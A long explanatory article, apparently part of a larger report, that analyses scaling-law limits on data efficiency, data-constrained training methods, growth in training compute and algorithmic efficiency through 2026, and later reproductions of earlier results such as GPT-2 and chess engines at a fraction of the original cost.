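Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, E is the error that no model can avoid, the second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data. For a given training budget, N × D is fixed, so a larger model has to train on fewer tokens.

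Suppose developers have divided their budget between size and data in the way that gives the lowest error. The most data that a larger model could save follows in four steps:

1. At the best division, moving a little computation from size to data makes no difference to the error. This means that a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b, so the size term is b/a times the data term.
2. The two terms together therefore add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
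3. As N goes to infinity, the size term falls to zero. The model can then reach the same error with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
4. Solving for the saving gives D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

The original constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, give a saving of about 8.5-fold. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024, and their constants, about 0.35 and 0.37, give about 7-fold. Patel rounds the limit to 10.

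A model of finite size saves less data. With 20 times as many parameters, which would make it about brain-sized by Patel's figures, a model would need a little under a quarter of the data. Training it would take more than four times as much computation, because the model grows by more than the data shrinks. Patel concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether", since they use thousands to millions of times less data.

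### What the calculation assumes

The limit follows from the formula, but only for a model whose developers began with the best division between size and data. Many small models are far from that division. The Chinchilla recommendation is about 20 tokens per parameter, but Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers may use 2,000 when they want a model that takes little compute to run. At that ratio the size term is about 3.4 times the data term, and the same algebra gives a possible saving of around 200-fold.

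Model size could therefore explain much more of the gap for self-driving cars. The computer in a recent Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has over a thousand times as many synapses, and a model that small may need far more driving data than a large one.

The formula also assumes that the model sees every token only once. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, points out that its predicted error grows without limit as the amount of data shrinks, when it should level off at the error of an untrained guess. The formula also can't represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and gets worse at predicting new ones.

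Another assumption is that size and data affect the error separately. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) by training models of five sizes on four amounts of text, repeating the text as many times as helped. Extra data reduced the error of large models more than that of small ones, whereas the Chinchilla formula predicts the same benefit for every size. They fitted a new formula that links size and data, and it predicted held-out results about five times as accurately. Applying the same algebra to their formula still gives a finite limit on the saving, though not necessarily the same one.

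People may never have matched a frontier model's prediction error. Branwen notes that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, although it is far worse at most other things. People get good at reasoning without ever getting that good at predicting text, so a person with 200 million words of experience hasn't reached the same error with less data. The calculation is a strong reason to doubt that enlarging today's models would make them learn from as little data as people do, but it can't be used to estimate how much data a different training method would need.

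### Training on a fixed amount of text

Developers have had little reason to get the most out of each token, because new web text has been plentiful. Kim and colleagues estimate that each year the supply grows by only about 3%, while the computation developers use to train models on it grows fourfold. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how well a model can do with a fixed amount of text and nearly unlimited computation.

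The simplest method is to repeat the text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that further passes help less and less. Kim and colleagues found that too many passes eventually make a model worse. Training on 200 million tokens, they prevented this by penalising large parameters up to about 30 times as strongly as usual, which makes memorising harder. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best result, even with unlimited computation.

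Averaging many models takes a lot of computing to run, but a smaller model can keep much of the benefit. Kim and colleagues trained a single model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. On mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with 100 million tokens, about as many words as a 12-year-old has heard. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters in short cycles. They saved a copy at the end of each cycle, then made the training steps larger again to push the model towards a different solution. Most copies also learned from the previous copy's predictions. The final system combines the copies' predictions and gives more weight to the most useful ones. The table shows how much fresh text a standard training method would need to do equally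 well.

| Method, using 100 million tokens | Passes through the text | Equivalent fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models, averaged | 256 | 1.0 billion tokens |
| q0 | 256 | 1.2 billion tokens |
| q0, larger run | 960 | 1.29 billion tokens |

The last row shows a 12.9-fold saving in data. But it took almost four times as many passes as the row above and increased the equivalent text by less than 8%, so the method seems close to its limit at this scale.

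The finished system was still far less capable than a 12-year-old. It answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores 25%. However, while the larger run gave the model a child's amount of text, it used only about 1 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the computation a child's brain does by age 12 on Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate.

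Branwen proposes an experiment closer to the missing one. Developers would train a model with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on a small, varied set of carefully chosen text. They would make large changes to the parameters at each step to keep the model from settling into memorising. Branwen expects the model to do badly until late in training and then to generalise much better than current models. Branwen calls the proposal speculative, and the evidence for it comes mostly from small networks on simple problems.

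Other methods create more varied examples from the same text. In 2025, Yang and colleagues introduced synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, in which a model learns to write one document from another on a similar subject, then produces new documents for the main model to train on. With models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, this achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have given.

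Xu and colleagues trained models to predict text from both complete versions and versions with random words hidden. They estimate that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much data. It also raised one model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 10 points, but that model had started below the 50% expected from guessing. Prediction error is better evidence that the method helps, because it improved at every model size.

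*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) gives theoretical support for using many models when data is fixed. If each model's size is also fixed, it is best to increase the number of models at least as fast as the training time for each. The error then falls as a power of the computation, towards a floor that extra computation can't lower.

### Learning from two hours of play

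Game-playing programs have made some of the largest gains in sample efficiency. EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024) learns to predict the results of its actions and searches through simulated moves before it acts. It also re-examines past play with its latest model, so it can learn from the same moment many times.

On a standard test that allows about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, the program's average score was 2.43 times the human score, and its median was 1.29 times. A few very high scores raised the average, including about 62,000 on Asterix, where the human score is 8,500. The program scored below the human level on 11 of the games. On Private Eye, which requires long exploration for rare rewards, it scored 100 points, while the human score is about 70,000. It did best mostly in fast games that reward the player often.

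In a 2021 conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the first version of EfficientZero was a sudden jump in sample efficiency. Branwen had guessed that the previous system, MuZero, would need about four times as many samples to do as well. Yudkowsky thought this was a large leap, while Christiano thought it was in line with gains of roughly fourfold and twofold in the two years before. Christiano also said that researchers would have expected this combination of methods to improve sample efficiency but reduce compute efficiency.

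Dreamer 4 took the use of imagined experience further. It learned Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised entirely inside its own model of the game. It was the first program to obtain diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without playing the real game during training, and it did substantially better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. Both results come from games, where a program can learn to predict the whole environment fairly well. Nobody has built an equally useful model of the world in general.

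### Paying for data with computation

Most of these methods save data by doing more computation on each example. The larger q0 run matched standard training on 1.29 billion tokens while using 12.9 times less data, but it processed 96 billion tokens in all, about 75 times as many as standard training. Xu and colleagues' method runs the model twice on each batch of text, and EfficientZero V2 simulates many moves for every real one.

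There are exceptions, such as the cellular-automaton patterns, which saved both text and computation. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) tests a change to the transformer that needed extra computation when text was scarce but saved it when text was plentiful. With 400 different tokens for each parameter, the change nearly halved the computation that a small model needed. Some gains of this kind take no extra computation, but the large savings in data so far have required a lot of it.

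The brain also appears to do much more computation per word than a model does. On Carlsmith's central estimate, it does about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by age 18, or roughly 3 × 10^15 for each of Patel's 200 million words. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 40 trillion tokens uses about 2.5 × 10^12 per token, around a thousand times less. In this example, the model gets 200,000 times as much text as the person but uses less than 200 times as much computation.

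Even the brain's language areas alone, at Jacob Cannell's estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s, use about ten times as much computation per word as the training run did. A data gap therefore isn't evidence of an equally large computation gap. A method that learned from as little text as a person does might need more computation than present training, though it could also need less.

Byrnes thinks replayed experience should still count when comparing how much data machines and people need. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games from 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the other 39,999,900, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million games important for understanding how the system learns. When people replay a memory, they mostly stop paying attention to their surroundings, so the replay takes the place of new experience. He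 accepts that such methods help engineers who are short of data, but he thinks they do little to explain why people need so much less.

One reader suggested that the brain might run unconscious simulations much faster than real time, which would make people more like EfficientZero than they appear. Byrnes found this implausible. If he is right, a person who plays a game for two hours gets far less practice, real or imagined, than the program gets from the same two hours. The program's score then shows that it can do well with little real data, but not that it learns as efficiently as a person.

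## How fast computing power and algorithmic efficiency have grown

Developers can work toward a given level of AI capability by using more computing or by finding methods that need less. Outsiders can estimate fairly well how fast computing has grown from chip sales and company accounts. Estimates of how fast methods improve are much less certain, ranging from under twofold to about sixtyfold a year.

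### Training runs and the chips behind them

The computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval four- to sixfold), or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which covers a wider set of models, shows growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

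Measured in orders of magnitude, about three quarters of this growth comes from higher spending and the rest from better chips. The cost of a frontier training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year. Together, these imply that computation grows about 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the measured rate, although the chip price figure only goes back to 2023.

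Epoch AI calculated the price figure by adding up the rated speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what buyers paid for them. Computing per dollar rose by an average of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The figure uses rated speeds, which real programs seldom reach.

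The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin. Total capacity, which includes chips from earlier years, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

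The computing power of individual AI supercomputers has grown about as fast as recent chip sales. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power use doubled every year. In March 2025 the largest system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips that cost $7 billion and drew 300 megawatts of power. Its successor, Colossus 2, has about as much computing capacity as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

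Training runs can't grow faster than the chip supply forever. Suppose one run uses 1% of the world's AI computation in a year. If runs grow fivefold a year and the supply grows 2.5-fold, a run's share doubles every year, and in less than seven years a run would need more than the whole supply.

So far the leading companies have avoided this limit by taking a larger share of the chips. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more closely on total chip production once they hold a much larger share. Speeding up production would be hard, because the industry already invests close to $1 trillion a year.

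Companies have also made training runs about 1.4 times as long each year, but that growth has a limit too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that runs could last a full year by around 2029, with a wide interval of 2026 to 2036. Runs much longer than a year are unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

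### Good news or bad news: the "AI and Compute" debate

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) reported that the computation used in the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or grown about elevenfold a year. Many readers took this as a sign that powerful AI was near, but Ben Garfinkel and Ryan Carey, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, saw that it could also mean powerful AI was far off.

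Garfinkel argues that if AI's existing abilities had taken far more computing than people thought, then each unit of computing had achieved less than they thought. Suppose a program's ability depends on its computation multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Someone who thought the program used 1,000 units and learns it used 100,000 should cut their estimate of its efficiency by a factor of 100. They should also expect less from the next thousand units.

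The inference works only if people know how capable the program is. In a game such as Go, wins and ratings show this. But nobody had a good measure of general ability in 2018, so the same news could have been a reason to think AI systems were more capable than they looked. Garfinkel's reading was the more natural one, but the optimists could still have been right.

Carey focused on whether the growth could continue. The computing used by the largest projects was growing 4 to 12 times as fast as the amount of computing a dollar buys, so the growth came mostly from companies spending more. He calculated that even a company the size of Google or Amazon could not keep this up for more than about two and a half years.

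He was right that the pace could not last. Doubling every 3.5 months from 2018 to 2026 would have multiplied the largest runs by about 180 million, whereas growing fivefold each year multiplies them by about 400,000. To pay for even this slower growth, companies found far more money than a 2018 research budget would have allowed.

Carey also proposed milestones for judging this growth. One was enough computation to run a human brain for 18 years, at which point AI might match an 18-year-old if its methods were as good as the brain's. Another was enough to run a brain for 300 years, roughly how long a person would need to play as many games of Go as AlphaGo Zero played while learning. At Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, these come to about 6 × 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4's training, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, passed both in 2023. GPT-4 knew far more than any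 18-year-old but could not do most of the jobs an 18-year-old can learn, which supports Garfinkel's suspicion that AI methods were inefficient, at least for that kind of learning.

### Retraining to a fixed score

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick a score and see how much computation each year's best method needs to reach it. If a 2012 network needs 1,000 units of computation and a 2016 network needs 100, the requirement has fallen tenfold in four years, or about 1.8-fold per year (the fourth root of ten).

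Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition model to AlexNet's score had fallen 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would have improved about 11-fold in that time. This approach needs few assumptions, but it measures only how much computing power new methods save in reaching an old standard.

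Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a similar test on language models. They trained small models with each year's published methods and public training data from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is again about 44-fold, this time over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP run, so the test captures little of the benefit of methods that help mainly at large scale.

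Retraining large models is too expensive for most researchers, but they can compare models that companies have already released. Aaron Scher did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He took scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks and divided the scale into levels. For each level, he drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least computation. The median slope implied that the computation needed to reach a level fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most gave 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

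### Adding time to a scaling law

A scaling law can separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation. In a simple version, a model's prediction error is

L = E + K/(g^t × C)^α

where E is the error that no model can avoid, C is training compute, t is the number of years since some starting date, and K and α are constants. The new part is g, the yearly gain in efficiency. If g is 3, then a model trained one year later gets as much from each FLOP as the older model got from three.

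Suppose that with one year's methods, ten times as much computation cuts the avoidable part of the error from 0.80 to 0.57. Two years later, another model reaches 0.57 with the original amount of computation. Two years of better methods had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computation, so g is the square root of ten, about 3.2.

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress from data on many published models. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved about every nine months. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of about eight months for text, which means efficiency grew slightly under threefold a year.

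The weakness of this method is that newer models are usually bigger too. If every model of 2023 had used a thousand times as much computation as every model of 2015, it would be impossible to separate the gains due to size from those due to better algorithms. The two trends are easier to separate in real data, but they are still close enough together to leave wide uncertainty intervals.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

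Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models score almost nothing on them and later ones get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and another team, gets round this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The scale assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability exceeds the difficulty.

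A small example shows how this links models that never took the same test:

1. Model A scores 50% on an easy test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty. Call both zero.
2. Model B scores 95% on the easy test. On a standard curve, that puts B about 3 units above it.
3. B scores 50% on a hard test, so the hard test's difficulty is also 3.
4. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 95%, which puts C at 6.

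The next step is to find how much capability extra computation buys. For this, Ho's team used three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within each family differ in size but share the same training methods, so a line through them gives the effect of computation alone:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k measures the benefit of more computation and b measures the quality of the methods. The three families gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much capability from computation alone, a developer would have to multiply computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Better methods therefore cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a sixth each year.

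The estimate depends heavily on which model family k comes from. The Llama 2 models give a fourfold fall a year and the Llama 3.1 models about twentyfold. Extra computation helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. Ho's team distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Across the families, and including statistical error, the estimates range from no progress to a fiftyfold fall a year.

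### Falling prices

Prices can be used to estimate inference compute, which the other methods leave out. Suppose running a benchmark on one company's model costs $10 in January, and by December another company's model gets the same score for $1.50. The price has fallen 6.7-fold. If chips have become 1.5 times cheaper for the same speed, that explains part of the fall and leaves a factor of about 4.4. If competition has also cut the sellers' markup by a factor of 1.5, the remaining factor of about three can be attributed to better algorithms.

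In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given benchmark score had been falling 5- to 10-fold a year. To reduce the effect of changing markups, they looked at open models, which any company can offer, and then divided by the improvement in hardware. They estimated that the remaining gain, from algorithmic efficiency, was about threefold a year.

This figure cannot be used to estimate a fall in training compute. Developers can cut the cost of running a model by training a smaller one for much longer, which reduces inference compute but can increase training compute. Falling prices are good evidence that more people can afford to use a given level of AI, but weaker evidence that more companies can afford to create it.

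### The results side by side

The table gives each result as a yearly fall in the computation needed for the same performance. The first three rows describe methods from before 2025, most of which predate today's ways of training.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Method | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 (historical) | 2012–2019 | Image recognition | Retraining to a fixed score | 1.7-fold | – |
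| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 (historical) | 2012–2022 | Image recognition | Scaling law with time | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (historical) | 2012–2023 | Language models, pretraining | Scaling law with time | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | To late 2025 | Language models, most capable | Joined benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Language models, catching up | Least computation at each level | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
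| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | To 2025 | Running language models | Prices | 3-fold | – |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Small language models, pretraining | Retraining | 1.9-fold | – |

The ranges for Erdil and Besiroglu and for Ho's 2024 paper are 95% confidence intervals. Scher's is an 80% range for his forecast for the following year, with a central guess of twentyfold.

### Why the estimates disagree

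Small differences in the yearly rate of efficiency progress compound quickly. Over three years, a threefold yearly gain cuts the computing requirement by a factor of 27, a sixfold gain by 216 and a sixtyfold gain by 216,000. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models how AI might speed up its own development. Existing estimates disagree more about the rate of efficiency progress than about any other input to that model.

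Part of the disagreement is about which training to count. In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, especially with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and successful actions. The estimates by Ho in 2024 and by Patel and Han cover only pretraining, so they leave out whatever the later stages have added.

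The later stages of training have added a great deal. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, which is their average error in predicting text before later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that this loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from the stages after pretraining, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

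Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A measure based on pretraining alone would show almost no progress across the three models.

Counting all training brings a different problem, because reinforcement learning often produces models that reason at length before they answer. If an old model takes 100 units of computation to train and one unit to answer a question, and a new model takes 10 units to train and 50 to answer, then efficiency measured by training compute has improved tenfold. But after two questions, the new model has used more computation in total. Some of the very fast rates for recent models may therefore partly reflect computation that has moved from training to use.

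Catching up with an existing ability also differs from reaching it first. A company that is catching up already knows the ability is possible, and can often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which is called distillation. The small model's training compute does not include the compute used for the large model, so the fall in computation looks bigger than it would be for a developer starting alone. Ho's team left distilled models out of their sixfold estimate for this reason. Scher set out to measure catching up, which makes his higher figure less surprising.

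Directly measuring the rate of efficiency gains for new abilities would have required training an enormous model years ago with the methods of the time, then comparing it with a modern model of equal ability. Researchers instead extrapolate from smaller models to estimate how the enormous one would have performed.

Wasteful models can also distort the comparison. Suppose an efficient developer could have reached some level of performance with 10 units of computation, but a less efficient rival reached it first with 100. A year later, someone reaches it with 5. The measured improvement is twentyfold, though the best methods have improved only twofold.

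One critic thought this explained Scher's result, and said the developers of Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model had used extra computation to make up for weaker methods. When Scher repeated the analysis without those two models, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so they were not the main cause. The critic accepted this but still found it worrying that one data point, probably Grok 3, could move the average so much.

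The models missing from the data may matter more than the wasteful ones. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less computation, but Scher left it out because he had no good estimate of its training compute. Including it would have made the fall in computation needed to reach that level less steep. Leading models that use computation wastefully don't always make progress look faster. When Ho's team followed the most efficient models of each date instead of the most capable, their central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold.

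The measured rate of progress also depends on scale, because some improvements, like the transformer, help large models much more than small ones. This is probably one reason Patel and Han's rate is so low. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare their newest methods with those from a few months earlier. Such comparisons should give a more useful figure, because scale changes little in that time, but companies rarely publish them.

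The same method can give very different estimates. Scher found that the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell twofold a year at one level and about 30,000-fold at another, though he fitted the latter to just seven months of releases. He did not take such extremes literally, and he and his critic expected much the same progress. The critic predicted that the level DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached in September 2025 with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP would need only 3 × 10^23 FLOP a year later. Scher thought this nearly 13-fold fall quite likely.

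This evidence suggests that the training compute needed to match an existing system has recently fallen roughly ten- to twentyfold each year. For new abilities, a three- to sixfold fall each year is more plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. Only the slower rate is relevant to how soon anyone could first train a human-level system, while the faster one is relevant to how soon others could follow.

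### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

When OpenAI published its loss figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use them to set common limits on how fast they advance. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He released Anthropic's own loss figures and wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with at most 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

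Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the same on social media and added that many of the models took far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a later clarification that the limit also covers reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

This is Garfinkel's argument in reverse. In 2018 people learned that AI's results had taken more computing than they had thought, which was a reason to think less of the methods. In 2026 they learned that the results had taken less computing than they had thought, so the methods must be better than they had seemed. The systems' abilities are also easier to check this time, because the systems have found proofs and completed paid projects.

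A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used less than five times as much computation as GPT-4, which came out about three years earlier. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of only three each year, they would have been worth a 27-fold increase in computation over those three years. On those figures, better methods contributed far more than extra computation to the difference between GPT-4 and these Claude models.

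Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, updated a month before Kaplan wrote, by contrast describes scale as the dominant cause of progress. The measured rates don't strongly support either view. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, compute accounts for about 59% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, compute's share is about 47%.

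Both accounts may be right about different models. Epoch AI's trend follows the largest training runs, and Kaplan was describing models trained with smaller ones. His remark about public estimates also raises doubt about the trend, which relies on such estimates when a company has not published its figures. If outsiders have overestimated other companies' training runs too, computation has grown by less than fivefold a year and algorithms account for more of the progress.

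Kaplan's statement does not rule out that the largest models used more. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public information, replied to backslashN that the figures are consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeding 10^26. Nesov had previously guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the smaller Opus 4 models and now guesses about a quarter of that. The statement also covers only released models, while Anthropic's chart includes three internal ones from August, September and November 2026, the last markedly more capable than anything the company has released.

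The pace may also have changed during 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR, the evaluation group that published the analysis, gives a range of four to ten times. Measures of capability did not speed up correspondingly.

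A faster fall in loss could come from more computation, better methods or both. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs, and that when it solved the problem it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. If so, the faster fall is partly a delayed gain, and extrapolating from it would overstate the future rate. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate these causes without knowing each model's training compute.

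Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test ideas before using them in a full training run. The training compute of the finished model does not include the computing used for those tests.

The final training run can be a small part of a developer's total spending on computing. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $140 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You. Much of that paid for serving customers, but the total is large enough that it could also have funded many experiments.

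Growth in computing power and growth in algorithmic efficiency are therefore linked. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in computing also produces better algorithms. They are unsure whether computing can keep growing at its present rate until 2030. If they are right about the link, a shortage of chips or money would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of training runs.

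## Why later methods need a fraction of the original computing

The first system to reach a new ability usually needs much more computing than later systems that match it. If human-level AI follows this pattern, the amount of computing the first such system uses will be a poor guide to how much the ability requires. A few older results are documented well enough to work out what fraction of the original computing was enough later, and where the savings came from.

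### GPT-2 for $73

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for a week. At $8 an hour per processor, that cost about $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, matched GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests, for about $73. He used nanochat, a small open program for training language models, and the run took 3.04 hours on eight H100 chips, according to his account (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years.

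In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes suggested how the 600 might divide.

| Source of the saving | Factor | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 6 | A dollar bought about 30% more computing each year |
| Learning algorithm | 5 | Better network designs and better rules for adjusting parameters |
| Optimisation | 2.5 | Code that gets more work out of the same chips |
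| Data | 8 | Selected educational web pages replaced pages linked from Reddit |

Byrnes chose these numbers to fit a total he already knew, so their product of 600 is not evidence for any one of them. He offered them only to check that his general picture was possible.

Only two of the four factors reduce the number of operations. The other two are better hardware, which lowers the price of each FLOP, and better code, which lets a chip run closer to its rated speed. By Byrnes's figures, the computation needed to match GPT-2 therefore fell to about 2.5% of the original, while the price fell to less than 0.2%.

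*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits algorithms with a 700-fold fall, between 2019 and 2026, in the training time needed to match GPT-2's error in predicting text, whereas Byrnes's split leaves only a factor of 100 for everything except hardware. The two measures differ, since a model can do well on CORE without predicting ordinary web text especially well, but a sevenfold disagreement about such a well-documented case is a reason not to trust any exact division.

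Optimisation can contribute only a small factor. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code which already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. One of Byrnes's readers collected published figures for large training runs and found that developers used 30% of their chips' rated speed in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in later runs. Engineers worked hard in those years, but much of their effort went into keeping ever larger clusters from slowing down.

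nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* lists a faster run, of 2.76 hours, a week after Karpathy's record. The changes behind it included lower-precision arithmetic and larger batches of text. By mid-March the record was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, an automated guide to software projects. One of the changes along the way was a switch to another dataset. At the same hourly price, the 1.65-hour run would cost about $40.

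### Chess on old computers

Chess allows the comparison in both directions, because old programs still work and new ones can run on old machines. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke tested Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs of its kind, in 10,000 games with different limits on how many positions it could examine. He then matched each limit to the speed of a real computer.

Stockfish reached Garry Kasparov's rating at 68 million instructions per second. An Intel 486 chip sold in 1994 runs about 70 million. In 1997, IBM still needed Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, to beat Kasparov. Hippke concludes that better programs reduced the computing needed by two to three orders of magnitude. Hans Moravec's figure for Deep Blue, 3 trillion instructions per second, would make the reduction about 44,000-fold, but that figure is rough because it converts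 the work of specialised chips into ordinary instructions.

The saving applies only to playing. Stockfish's developers tune it by playing enormous numbers of test games on modern machines, so a programmer in 1994 could have run the finished program on a 486 but would have struggled to develop it on one. Hippke also kept the memory at a modern size, which may overstate how well the old computer would have played.

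Old chess programs play worse than new ones even on the same modern hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke set a version of Rebel, a leading program of the 1990s, against a recent Stockfish on the same computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so he couldn't measure how much extra computing it needed to match Stockfish. He then compared two versions of Stockfish and found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Desktop processors became about eight times as fast over the same period. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, though he expected longer games to give a similar result.

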